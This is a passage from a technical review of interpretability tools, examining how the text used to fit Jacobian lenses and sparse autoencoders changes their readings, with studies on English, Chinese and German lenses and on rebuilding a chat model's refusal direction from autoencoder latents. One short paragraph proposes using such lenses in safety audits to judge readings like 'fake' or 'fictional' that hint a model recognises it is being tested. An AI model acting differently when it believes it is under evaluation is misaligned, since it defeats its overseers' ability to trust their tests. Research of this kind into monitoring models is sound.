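Even a full test might have missed such a change, because "no improvement" refers to scores on tasks with known intermediate concepts. A lens gets credit if the concept appears among its top words at any layer. Two lenses could therefore score the same and still give different top words for a particular hidden state.

A researcher also can't use the usual check for a tuned lens, which is to measure the KL divergence from the model's output on the reading text. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens did worse on this measure than the tuned lens at every depth, and worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage because the lens is meant to show intermediate steps as well as the answer. But it means no simple loss would reveal an unsuitable corpus.

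### How many prompts are enough

On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 prompts, and more prompts brought modest gains. The reviewer reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts from the Pile, and used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for some experiments. Using fewer prompts saves compute because each prompt needs a separate backward pass for every coordinate of the hidden state, which means 4,096 passes for a model with 4,096-dimensional states.

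*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The broad difference between early and late layers appeared with a single prompt, and the results from 100 prompts closely resembled those from 1,000.

An independent engineering study fitted lenses for GPT-2 medium on 128-token passages of WikiText-2 and found that the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. Layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so a sample large enough for late layers may be too small for early ones. The study supports Anthropic's advice that about 100 prompts make a usable lens.

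All these results concern sampling error. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the lenses that two corpora would give with unlimited text, and let $\hat J_A$ and $\hat J_B$ be estimates from $n$ independent prompts each. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat J_A - \hat J_B\|^2 = \|J_A - J_B\|^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much single-prompt Jacobians vary within each corpus. More prompts shrink the last term and leave $\|J_A - J_B\|^2$ alone. In the toy network, two samples of 100 states from corpus C typically give slopes about 0.06 apart, and two samples of 1,000 give slopes about 0.02 apart. The difference between C and D remains 0.5 however many states the researcher collects.

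*JLD* (2026) adapts the lens to measure how similar two images look. It aims to test whether the lens depends strongly on the choice of unlabelled corpus, and compares small subsets and separate halves of one set of 100 images. The halves overlapped with the full fit by 0.935 to 0.963, where 1 means identical. Because every image came from the same collection, this measures how much the lens depends on the sample rather than on the choice of corpus. *JLD* still recommends collecting about 100 representative images when refitting the lens for a new domain, and saving a record of the corpus and random seed with it.

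### A failed replication on GPT-2

One attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium found that the Jacobian lens did worse at almost every layer. The experimenters fitted it on 30 sequences and later on 150, without naming the source of the text. They tested both lenses on 60 held-out prompts by measuring how high each ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The experimenters count the remaining layer as a win but call it a rounding error, since the ranks were 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

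The experimenters also tested predictions up to five tokens ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage. But it assigned the tokens that actually followed a log-probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did on GPT-2 small, and 5 to 7 nats lower on GPT-2 medium.

The Jacobian lens's worse performance on the next token is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness on Sonnet 4.5. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, although the test still measures prediction of the text's exact words rather than the intermediate concepts the lens is meant to find. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

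The experimenters tested several explanations. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little, and correcting for common tokens changed the ranks but not which lens did better. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence helped much more, improving the average rank in early layers from 8,320 with none left out to 1,937 with 16 and 408 with 32, though this was still far behind the logit lens. So the choice of positions within the same text can matter a lot in a small model, even though Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from it on Sonnet 4.5.

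The engineering study offers another explanation. On GPT-2 medium, the strongest directions in the average Jacobian had about ten times the gain of the path that carries the hidden state forward unchanged, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ improved next-token predictions at every layer, and at layer 12 the corrected lens slightly beat the logit lens. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the estimator. But OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, so WikiText was a poor substitute for pretraining text. Neither project refitted the lens on web pages like those GPT-2 was trained on.

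### What people use instead

Since Anthropic did not release its text, others have had to choose a substitute. Many choose WikiText, probably because Anthropic's library includes a function that loads it. The function appears in the code in *jacobian lens*, a page of lenses on Hugging Face. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses 1,000 WikiText-103 prompts and describes the procedure as the original study's recipe. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models, fitted on 25 prompts from Pile-10k, a small sample of the Pile, and calls its recipe "paper-faithful". The two recipes also skip different numbers of opening positions, 16 and 4 respectively. Both follow the published formula, but Wikipedia is a narrow substitute for pretraining data.

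Three projects have fitted lenses for Qwen3-8B, each on different text. One of them, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), counts words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the lens's readings.

| Work | Fitting corpus | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | FineWeb (web pages) | 1,000 |
| Yan and colleagues | WikiText | 200 |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | Generic chain-of-thought texts | 24 |

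The 24 texts together contain at most 3,072 tokens. Using them for every version of the model keeps the lens constant, so the lens can't by itself create a difference between versions. The absolute number of "false" words is less reliable, because text full of step-by-step reasoning may contain unusually many corrections and doubts.

Some choices of text fit the model or the task better. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reads Minerva-7B with a lens fitted on 100 sequences of Italian Wikipedia, and *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* uses mathematics prompts for a Qwen model. Others fit less well. *jspace-lenses* includes a lens for a DeepSeek coding model fitted on 40 WikiText prompts, which presumably contain hardly any code. *jspace lenses*, a separate collection, uses WikiText for chat versions of Gemma 4.

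Documentation is also uneven. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces lenses for 36 models on the interpretability site Neuronpedia but does not name the corpus used to fit them.

### Agreement between lenses

People who publish a refit often check it against an existing lens. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reproduced a published Qwen3.5-4B lens with a cosine similarity of 0.9984, where 1 means the same direction. Both lenses used 25 documents from Pile-10k. The match is good evidence that the code is right, but a defect in the corpus would affect both lenses equally. Two lenses fitted on separate samples of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.9870, which reflects sampling error within one corpus.

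High similarity scores can also mislead, because each layer adds to the hidden state, which gives every Jacobian a large identity part unrelated to the text. The Olmo lenses' maker found that a randomly initialised model scored 0.509 against the fully trained one, but only 0.008 without the identity part. An early version of the code that read the neighbouring layer by mistake still scored 0.96 against the published lens.

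Low similarity between two lenses is hard to interpret when the corpus is unknown. For Pythia-70M, the software behind the DeepSeek lens produced a lens whose similarity to Neuronpedia's ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the layer. The low score at the worst layer could come from differences in the code, the sample or the kind of text.

A researcher could isolate the effect of the corpus by fitting two lenses on separate samples of one kind of text and two on separate samples of another, using the same code, target layer and number of prompts. If lenses fitted on different kinds of text disagree much more than lenses fitted on the same kind, the kind of text is the cause. He et al. made this comparison using fitting corpora in different languages.

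## English, Chinese and German lenses on the same hidden states

He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt meaning "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is" and read the hidden state at layer 26 with two Jacobian lenses, one fitted on English web text and the other on Chinese web text. They built both lenses with the same code, seed and procedure. The English lens gave "London" as its top token, and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

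### How often the lenses disagree

The experiment covers two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. For each Jacobian lens, He and colleagues averaged the derivatives over 100 texts in one language from C4, a large collection of web pages. For Qwen, they also made versions with 300 texts. Within each model, they applied all the lenses to the same hidden states, taken from the last position of each prompt at four layers. They used 80 prompts to compare English with Chinese and 90 to compare English with German.

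They also fitted ridge lenses on Qwen. A ridge lens closely resembles the tuned lens, with a map estimated by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens. The layers, from first to fourth, are 21, 24, 26 and 29 for Qwen and 22, 26, 28 and 31 for Ministral.

| Lenses compared | Texts per lens | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
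|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen: English and Chinese Jacobian | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen: English and German Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen: English and German Jacobian | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen: English and Chinese ridge | 100 | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen: English Jacobian and English ridge | 100 | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |
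| Ministral: English and Chinese Jacobian, first pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral: English and Chinese Jacobian, second pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral: two English Jacobian | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral: two Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The German lenses show that the effect doesn't require different writing systems. English and German share an alphabet, and He and colleagues left out cognates, yet the lenses disagreed on up to 87 percent of prompts.

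The choice of corpus can also change which language the model seems to be using. For each prompt, He and colleagues found the most common script among the top tokens across the layers. On 39 of 80 Qwen prompts, that script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This happened less often with 300 texts per lens. It never happened on control prompts whose expected answer was a digit or a name written the same way in both languages, so the Chinese lens does not turn every state into Chinese characters.

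### Refits within a language

The two English lenses and the two Chinese lenses on Ministral are the most important control in the experiment, because a top token can change for trivial reasons. If "London" scores 5.00 and 伦敦 scores 4.99, almost any change to the lens could reverse their order, even training it on a new sample of the same kind of text.

To measure how often a new sample of text changes the top token, He and colleagues fitted each pair of same-language lenses on separate sets of 100 texts. At layer 22, refitting changed the top token on at most 8 of the 80 prompts, while switching languages changed it on all 80. At layer 31, where English and Chinese disagree least, refitting changed it 4 to 5 percent of the time and switching languages 64 to 65 percent. Sampling error and near-ties can explain only a small part of the difference between languages.

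Qwen has one lens per language at each sample size and no refits, but the lenses fitted on 300 texts give some evidence that sampling error did not cause most of the disagreement. If the texts are independent, tripling their number cuts the sampling part of the squared difference between two lenses to a third. The disagreement rates should have fallen clearly if sampling error were the main cause, but none fell by more than 5 percentage points, and some rose.

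The 94 percent figure for the ridge lenses is less certain because those lenses were neither refitted nor fitted on more text. Ridge regression also needs more data than averaging derivatives does, because it has to estimate a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix from pairs of states, whereas each text gives a full Jacobian. If the texts had 128 tokens each, as on Ministral, 100 of them would supply only 12,800 positions. Two ridge lenses fitted on separate English samples might therefore disagree quite often.

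Refitting the Jacobian lenses would take little compute. He et al. needed about 11 hours on one A40 graphics processor to fit a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts, so fitting a second English lens and a second Chinese lens would take about 22 hours.

### Two methods on the same English text

Changing the method can alter the top token about as often as changing the language. When both were fitted on English text, Qwen's Jacobian and ridge lenses gave different top tokens on 92 percent of prompts at layer 21 and on 49 percent at layers 26 and 29. Sampling error in the ridge lens may explain part of this, but some disagreement would remain even with unlimited text. Yan and colleagues derived a formula for the gap between an average slope and a regression slope, which shows that the gap is zero only under special conditions, such as Gaussian hidden states.

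A researcher who reports that a fitted lens gives English words at layer 21 therefore needs to name both the method and the corpus. Two methods applied to the same corpus could agree only because both favour its language.

### Why the fitting language can determine the word

A simple model shows how a state with no particular language could produce "London" with one lens and 伦敦 with another. Suppose the hidden state has a coordinate $c$ that represents the city, and the later layers name the city in the language of the surrounding text. In an English text, increasing $c$ by 1 raises the score of "London" by 1 and leaves 伦敦 unchanged. In a Chinese text, it does the reverse. If a share $e$ of the fitting corpus is English and the rest is Chinese, the average slopes give

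$$\text{score}(\text{London}) = e\,c, \qquad \text{score}(\text{伦敦}) = (1-e)\,c$$

The hidden state determines which city the lens names. For any positive $c$, the language of that name depends on the corpus, with "London" ranked first when more than half the corpus is English and 伦敦 first when less than half is.

He and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the theory of Ostrow and colleagues. They show that the direction a Jacobian lens uses to score a token $q$ is

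$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle u_i, w_q\rangle\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction in the hidden state, $u_i$ is the average direction of the model's response to it, $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that response, and $w_q$ is the token's row in the unembedding. Two corpora can give the same $v_i$ for the city but different $u_i$, which point towards different words.

Ostrow and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the context changes the meaning of a token. In each sequence, a "key" determines how a model must interpret the next observation. The frequency of each key affects how consistent a token's effect is across contexts, much as the mix of languages does in the London example.

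### Shared features behind different tokens

To test whether "London" and 伦敦 reflect the same content, He and colleagues divide each token's score into parts. Their sparse autoencoder works on the rows of the unembedding, one for each token, and rewrites each row as a mean plus a few learned directions:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v$$

The directions $d_i$ are the readout features, and $r_v$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A lens turns the hidden state into a vector $\tilde h$, and the token's score is the dot product of $\tilde h$ and $w_v$. Feature $i$ therefore contributes $z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h \cdot d_i)$ to the score. He et al. call the feature with the largest absolute contribution the dominant feature. For each model, they analyse every lens with the same features.

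In an invented example, the row for "London" is an English direction plus three times a city direction, and the row for 伦敦 is a Chinese direction plus three times the same city direction.

| Lens | City | English | Chinese | Score of "London" | Score of 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 13 |
| Chinese | 4 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 14 |

The middle columns show how strongly the lens's output aligns with each direction. The top token differs between the two lenses, but the city direction contributes 12 points to both tokens with either lens.

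In the actual London example, one feature similarly dominates both scores. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 51 percent of prompts but had the same dominant feature on 75 percent. So on at least 26 percent of prompts, the lenses gave different top tokens but shared a dominant feature. Across all four layers, He and colleagues found that when the top tokens differed, the lenses shared a dominant feature in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and 60 to 61 percent on Ministral.

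Agreement was lower at the earliest layer tested in each model. It was 26 percent at Qwen's layer 21 with 100 texts per lens, and 44 to 45 percent at Ministral's layer 22. At those layers, the lenses often differ in more than which of two translations of a word they give.

A dominant feature could also match for an uninteresting reason, such as contributing to every common token. He and colleagues guard against this by comparing all the contributions to a score. The average cosine similarity between English and Chinese lenses was about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for pairs of different concepts from the same kind of task. Refits within a language on Ministral reached 0.98 to 0.99. The lenses have much in common, but they differ by far more than sampling error.

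Some of that difference arises because each lens's contributions are for its own top token, and "London" and 伦敦 have different rows in the unembedding. Comparing the same token's scores under both lenses would isolate the change in the lens.

The features depend somewhat on English text, though not on the corpora used to fit the lenses. He and colleagues ran English Wikipedia passages through each model to choose which unembedding rows to show the autoencoder more often, and their training loss gives extra weight to the top tokens on those passages. The autoencoder may therefore have been trained less on Chinese rows. Repeating the analysis with features trained using Chinese passages would show whether this matters.

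Shared features also don't establish what the model uses in its computation. When He and colleagues tested removing a feature, they changed only the vector that enters the final scoring step, so the later layers never ran on the altered state.

### The claim that models think in English

The idea that multilingual models work internally in English predates the Jacobian lens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the logit lens to compare the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent at each layer. It excluded words that began with the same token in English and the other language, since that token could belong to either. It found that the models pass through an English-like stage before producing the target language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the same lens to sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

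The choice of fitting text can't affect these readings directly, because the logit lens isn't fitted to any text. But the logit lens is still only one way to map hidden states to tokens, and it may favour English. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests that English tokens may have somewhat longer unembedding vectors. Longer vectors give more variable scores, so English tokens would appear more often among the highest scores even if the hidden state favoured no language.

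Results with the logit lens also differ between models. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found an English stage in the models in its main experiment but not in Qwen1.5, a family it describes as not centred on English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared models trained mostly on English, models given further training in a second language, and models trained from scratch mostly on other languages.

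The claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is more vulnerable to the choice of fitting text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" at intermediate layers, alongside the Chinese answer 大. They suggest that the model "thinks in English" in some sense. But they don't report the languages of their fitting corpus, and a lens fitted mainly on English web text would probably favour English words. A lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown only Chinese words for the same states.

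As a second piece of evidence, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the components for "big" and "bigger" in the model's states with those for "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This shows that the model uses something along those directions to produce its Chinese answer, whatever words the lens attaches to them.

It doesn't show that the directions are specifically English. In the simple model above, the lens directions for "London" and 伦敦 are the same coordinate $c$, so replacing either would change the city in any language. Real directions presumably overlap less. A better test would be to repeat the replacement with directions from a lens fitted on Chinese text. If they worked equally well, there would be little reason to call the representation English.

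The outside review comes close to such a test. The reviewer and two co-workers reproduced the multilingual result on Qwen 3.6 27B, for both reading and replacing words, and used the corresponding Chinese tokens as a comparison. But the 25 Pile prompts used to train their main lens may well have contained no Chinese, which would put the Chinese tokens at a disadvantage. The reviewer suspects that Chinese models use a mix of Chinese and English internally.

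Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a model can handle the language of its output separately from the concepts it works with. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the direction that the lens labels "Spanish" apparently isn't what keeps the model writing in Spanish. The results were similar on eight passages in all.

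Other evidence of shared representations doesn't depend on which language a lens's top words are in. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and used sparse features to trace their computations. The models used very similar features across languages and relied on language-specific ones mainly in later layers, where they produce the output. Models trained without English had the same shared structure.

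This supports the idea that models often represent a concept in a form shared by several languages, and counts against the idea that this form has to be English. The tracing tools are also fitted to data, so they too depend on the choice of corpus. But their features don't come labelled with English or Chinese words, so the language of the corpus can't as directly determine which language the model appears to use in its computation.

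### A corpus in the model's own language proportions

A Jacobian lens fitted on a corpus that matches the model's pretraining languages would measure which words a state makes the model more likely to output, averaged over text like its pretraining data. That is a reasonable thing to measure, and matching the languages would make the choice of corpus less arbitrary, but it would not necessarily settle which lens is right.

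It wouldn't reveal the language of the computation. Suppose 90 percent of a model's pretraining text is English and 10 percent is Chinese. In the simple model, a language-neutral state with $c = 2$ gives "London" a score of 1.8 and 伦敦 a score of 0.2. A researcher could take this as strong evidence that the model computes in English, but the 9-to-1 ratio comes entirely from the corpus.

A corpus in which both languages influence the lens equally would be more useful for this question. In the simple model, the two words would then get equal scores, so any consistent preference would have to come from the state or the unembedding. Equal numbers of tokens might not be enough, because some positions affect a Jacobian lens much more than others, and one language could supply more of those positions. Researchers could also fit one lens per language and report both readings. If the English lens gives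 English words and the Chinese lens gives Chinese words for prompts in every language, the language of the words is weak evidence about the state.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to He and colleagues or a replication of their experiment yet. They tested two models with lenses fitted on text in three languages, and read only the last position of each prompt. On Ministral, the tested layers begin about two-thirds of the way through the network, so the results don't show what happens in earlier layers.

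He and colleagues propose extending the approach to safety audits. A researcher would keep the language and task fixed, vary how often oversight is discussed in the fitting corpus, and apply the resulting lenses to the same hidden states. This would help judge readings such as "fake" and "fictional" in alignment evaluations, because a corpus with many discussions of tests might make those words more likely to appear.

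## Sparse autoencoders trained on web text and used on chat

Developers pretrain chat models mostly on web pages, books and code, but people use them for conversations. A researcher training a sparse autoencoder for a chat model must therefore choose which kind of text to run through the model. Some researchers still choose web text. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), for example, uses autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, for chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

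The choice of training text affects an autoencoder differently from a lens. The English and Chinese lenses both produced the capital of the UK, and their outputs differed only in the word for it. If an autoencoder has no latent for a concept because the concept was rare in its corpus, the concept is missing from the reading or shows up as several latents that seem to be about other things.

### Rebuilding a refusal direction from latents

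In November 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two autoencoders on hidden states from the middle of the network, one with text from the Pile and one with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chat models. Both used the same settings, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens each. The researchers also put each Pile document into the model's chat format as a user message, so both corpora contained the markers that separate turns.

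They first ran standard checks on 20 passages of each kind of text. The last column of the table gives the rise in the model's prediction loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real hidden state.

| Training text | Test text | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
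| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

On the kind of text it was trained on, each autoencoder explains 6 to 7 percentage points more variance than the other and uses fewer active latents. By these numbers, the Pile autoencoder looks somewhat worse on chat but still usable.

The main test concerned a single concept. Arditi et al. had earlier traced refusals in chat models largely to one direction in the hidden states. To find it, a researcher averages the states at the end of harmful instructions, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts:

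$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions. They then passed the same states through each autoencoder and subtracted the averages of the reconstructions. The autoencoder's constant $\mu$ cancels, which leaves

$$\hat r = \sum_i \left(\bar z_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i$$

The coefficient of each latent is thus how much more active it is on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The LMSYS autoencoder's $\hat r$ was much closer in direction to $r$ than the Pile autoencoder's, and it had a lower relative error, $\|r - \hat r\|^2 / \|r\|^2$. This error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 when $\hat r = 0$.

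Even a faithful reconstruction would be hard to understand if it were spread over thousands of latents. So the researchers kept only the $k$ latents with the largest coefficients, refit their weights by least squares, and measured the error again. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 latents to reach a lower error than a single latent from the LMSYS autoencoder.

They also looked at the three latents with the largest coefficients in each autoencoder and described what made them active on chat text.

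| Training text | Coefficient | Where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1.55 | End of a harmful request |
| LMSYS | 0.92 | End of a harmful request, often a sexual one |
| LMSYS | −0.79 | End of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 1.18 | Chat markers, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and some chat markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | End of a harmless instruction |

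The researchers call these inspections shallow, but the contrast is easy to see. The first Pile latent is a little odd, because the Pile contained no assistant replies. It presumably responds to the marker that ends any turn, whoever wrote the turn.

Kissane and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the LMSYS instructions without the replies. It reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile autoencoder did, despite training on only 100 million tokens, a quarter as many. This makes sense because $r$ is computed from states that precede any reply.

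To test whether the text or the model mattered more, they trained two more autoencoders on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, using the same two corpora. The base autoencoder trained on LMSYS reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat autoencoder trained on the Pile, so for this concept the text mattered more. But according to later work on Qwen2.5, the base models in that family had already trained on a good deal of conversation. If that was also true of Qwen1.5, its base model may not have differed much from the chat model, which could partly explain the result.

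The study covers one layer of one small model, which the researchers chose because it had a clear refusal direction. They trained only one autoencoder on each corpus, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random seed. The difference between one latent and more than 32 is probably too large for the seed to explain, but the names of individual latents could easily change with a different seed.

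### Why a rare concept may get no latent

Kissane and colleagues attribute the result to competition for latents. The Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but very few harmful requests to an assistant. They cite Templeton et al., who found that a concept's frequency in the training text largely determines whether it gets a latent, and that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

A small calculation shows how the concept can end up split. The autoencoders in this study are trained with a penalty added to the squared error, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, and have no fixed $k$ or other hard limit on active latents. Suppose the state at the end of a harmful request is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for harm and one for the end of an instruction, and that both are common enough to have their own latents. The autoencoder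 can reconstruct the state exactly by activating each latent at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dedicated latent pointing halfway between the two directions would also reconstruct it exactly, at strength $\sqrt 2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

The dedicated latent therefore lowers the loss by $0.59\lambda$ each time such a request ends. If that happens on one token in a thousand in a chat corpus and one in a million in web text, the average reduction per token is a thousand times larger on chat. On web text, almost any other use of the latent would lower the loss more, so an SAE trained there represents a harmful request as "harm" plus "end of an instruction". That description is correct but doesn't distinguish requests the model will refuse.

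If the state also contains a third direction that occurs only in harmful requests, the autoencoder trained on web text may drop it, because ignoring it adds error on only one token in a million. No other latent covers this direction, so the reconstruction would then omit it. The part of the refusal direction that the Pile autoencoder failed to reconstruct may include such components.

A Pile document put in chat format becomes one long user message, so the corpus has only one end-of-message position per document. If the documents average 1,000 tokens and real instructions average 100, these positions are a tenth as common in the Pile corpus as in the instructions, regardless of subject. Cutting the documents into short messages would show how much of the difference comes from message length.

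Kissane and colleagues report that Bricken et al. added synthetic text about bioweapons to a pretraining corpus and got more latents on the subject, which also supports the frequency explanation. The same reasoning suggests that a corpus can be too narrow. In the discussion under the refusal study, someone asked what would happen if the corpus consisted only of refusals. The person who replied guessed that the autoencoder would use its spare capacity for niche combinations of the few concepts available, dividing one idea among many overly specific latents.

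### Autoencoders from base models

Earlier evidence for using pretraining text comes from *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), which the same team had published a few months before. They trained one autoencoder on a base model and one on its chat version, using the Pile for both, and then swapped them. On Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, either autoencoder reconstructed either model's states about equally well. The swap failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually far from the base model's. The comparison excludes states with extremely large vectors, such as those at the start-of-text marker. These make up fewer than 1 percent of states, and neither autoencoder could reconstruct them in the other model.

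The team fixed that problem by continuing to train the Mistral base autoencoder on the chat model's activations for only 5 million tokens, which gave about the same quality as training from scratch on 800 million. Those 5 million tokens also came from the Pile, so the extra training adapted the autoencoder to a new model but not to new text.

The swap changes the model but keeps the fitting corpus, as did the tuned lens's transfer from LLaMA to Vicuna. The result of the swap is compatible with the refusal study, in which the text made the difference. The team also briefly tested conversation, using about 50 instructions and Mistral's replies, and found that both autoencoders reconstructed states from this text less well than states from the Pile.

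In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separate the two changes on a larger scale. They studied six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). For each base model, they trained autoencoders on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, at about 35, 55 and 75 percent of the network's depth. Each autoencoder has 65,536 latents, 100 of them active at a time. They measured the fraction of the variance in the hidden states that the reconstruction leaves unexplained.

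Switching from SlimPajama to LMSYS conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised this measure by about 5 percent. Also switching to the chat model's states added another 2 to 3 percent. The transferred autoencoders were about 9 percent worse than those trained on the chat models with chat text. Galichin and colleagues summarise the loss as 5 to 10 percent and describe the transfer as robust. The exception is Qwen2.5, which lost very little in any setting, and they suggest this is because its base models had already seen many conversations.

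The breakdown agrees with the refusal study in one respect, because changing the text hurt performance about twice as much as changing the model. The autoencoders trained on chat also did better in every setting, even though they had only 0.5 billion training tokens, a quarter as many as the others.

Galichin and colleagues explain the transfer by what they call feature drift. Fine-tuning, in their view, mostly changes when existing latents are active and adds few new concepts. To test this, they ran both versions of each model on the same SlimPajama text and selected tokens where the two hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 percent of the total depending on the layer. On those tokens they calculated

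$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

with both squared distances averaged over tokens. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base autoencoder's reconstruction was closer to the chat state than the base model's own state was. This is decent evidence that the dictionary covers much of what fine-tuning changed. But the selection of tokens makes the denominator large, and the text was SlimPajama throughout, so the test shows nothing about concepts that appear mainly in conversations.

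### What an average hides

The percentages in *Feature Drift* could be percentage points or relative increases. If they are points, the Pile autoencoder in the refusal study would pass the same test, because it left 24.6 percent of the variance in chat states unexplained, 5.7 points more than the LMSYS autoencoder's 18.8 percent. So an autoencoder can transfer well by this standard and still need more than 32 latents to match a single latent from a chat-trained autoencoder on a concept that matters for safety.

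A concept that appears at one position in an uncommon kind of prompt can barely affect an average over all tokens. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to use reconstruction to judge how many concepts an autoencoder has found. On artificial data whose true features were known in advance, autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also criticises most studies for relying on proxies such as reconstruction error and rarely comparing rigorously with standard baselines.

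*Feature Drift* also reconstructs the refusal direction for Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues took the base autoencoder trained on SlimPajama, picked the latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model, and fitted weights for them.

| Number of latents | Relative error | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.811 | 0.44 |
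| 64 | 0.738 | 0.51 |

Even with 64 latents, the fit misses almost three quarters of the direction's squared length. Part of the error comes from the method, which allowed only positive weights and only latents that activate more on harmful instructions. In the Qwen study, one of the three strongest latents had a negative coefficient because it marked harmless instructions. Galichin and colleagues did not repeat the fit with their chat-trained autoencoder, so we can't tell from the table how much better it would have done. Still, an autoencoder trained on pretraining-style text has the same weakness in a second model family.

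When they picked latents by their activity in the base model instead, 64 latents left an error of 0.882, and only five of them were also among the 64 picked using the chat model. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning made the model use different existing latents. It may also mean that the dictionary has no good latent for refusal, and that the method picks latents that merely happen to be close.

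### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o

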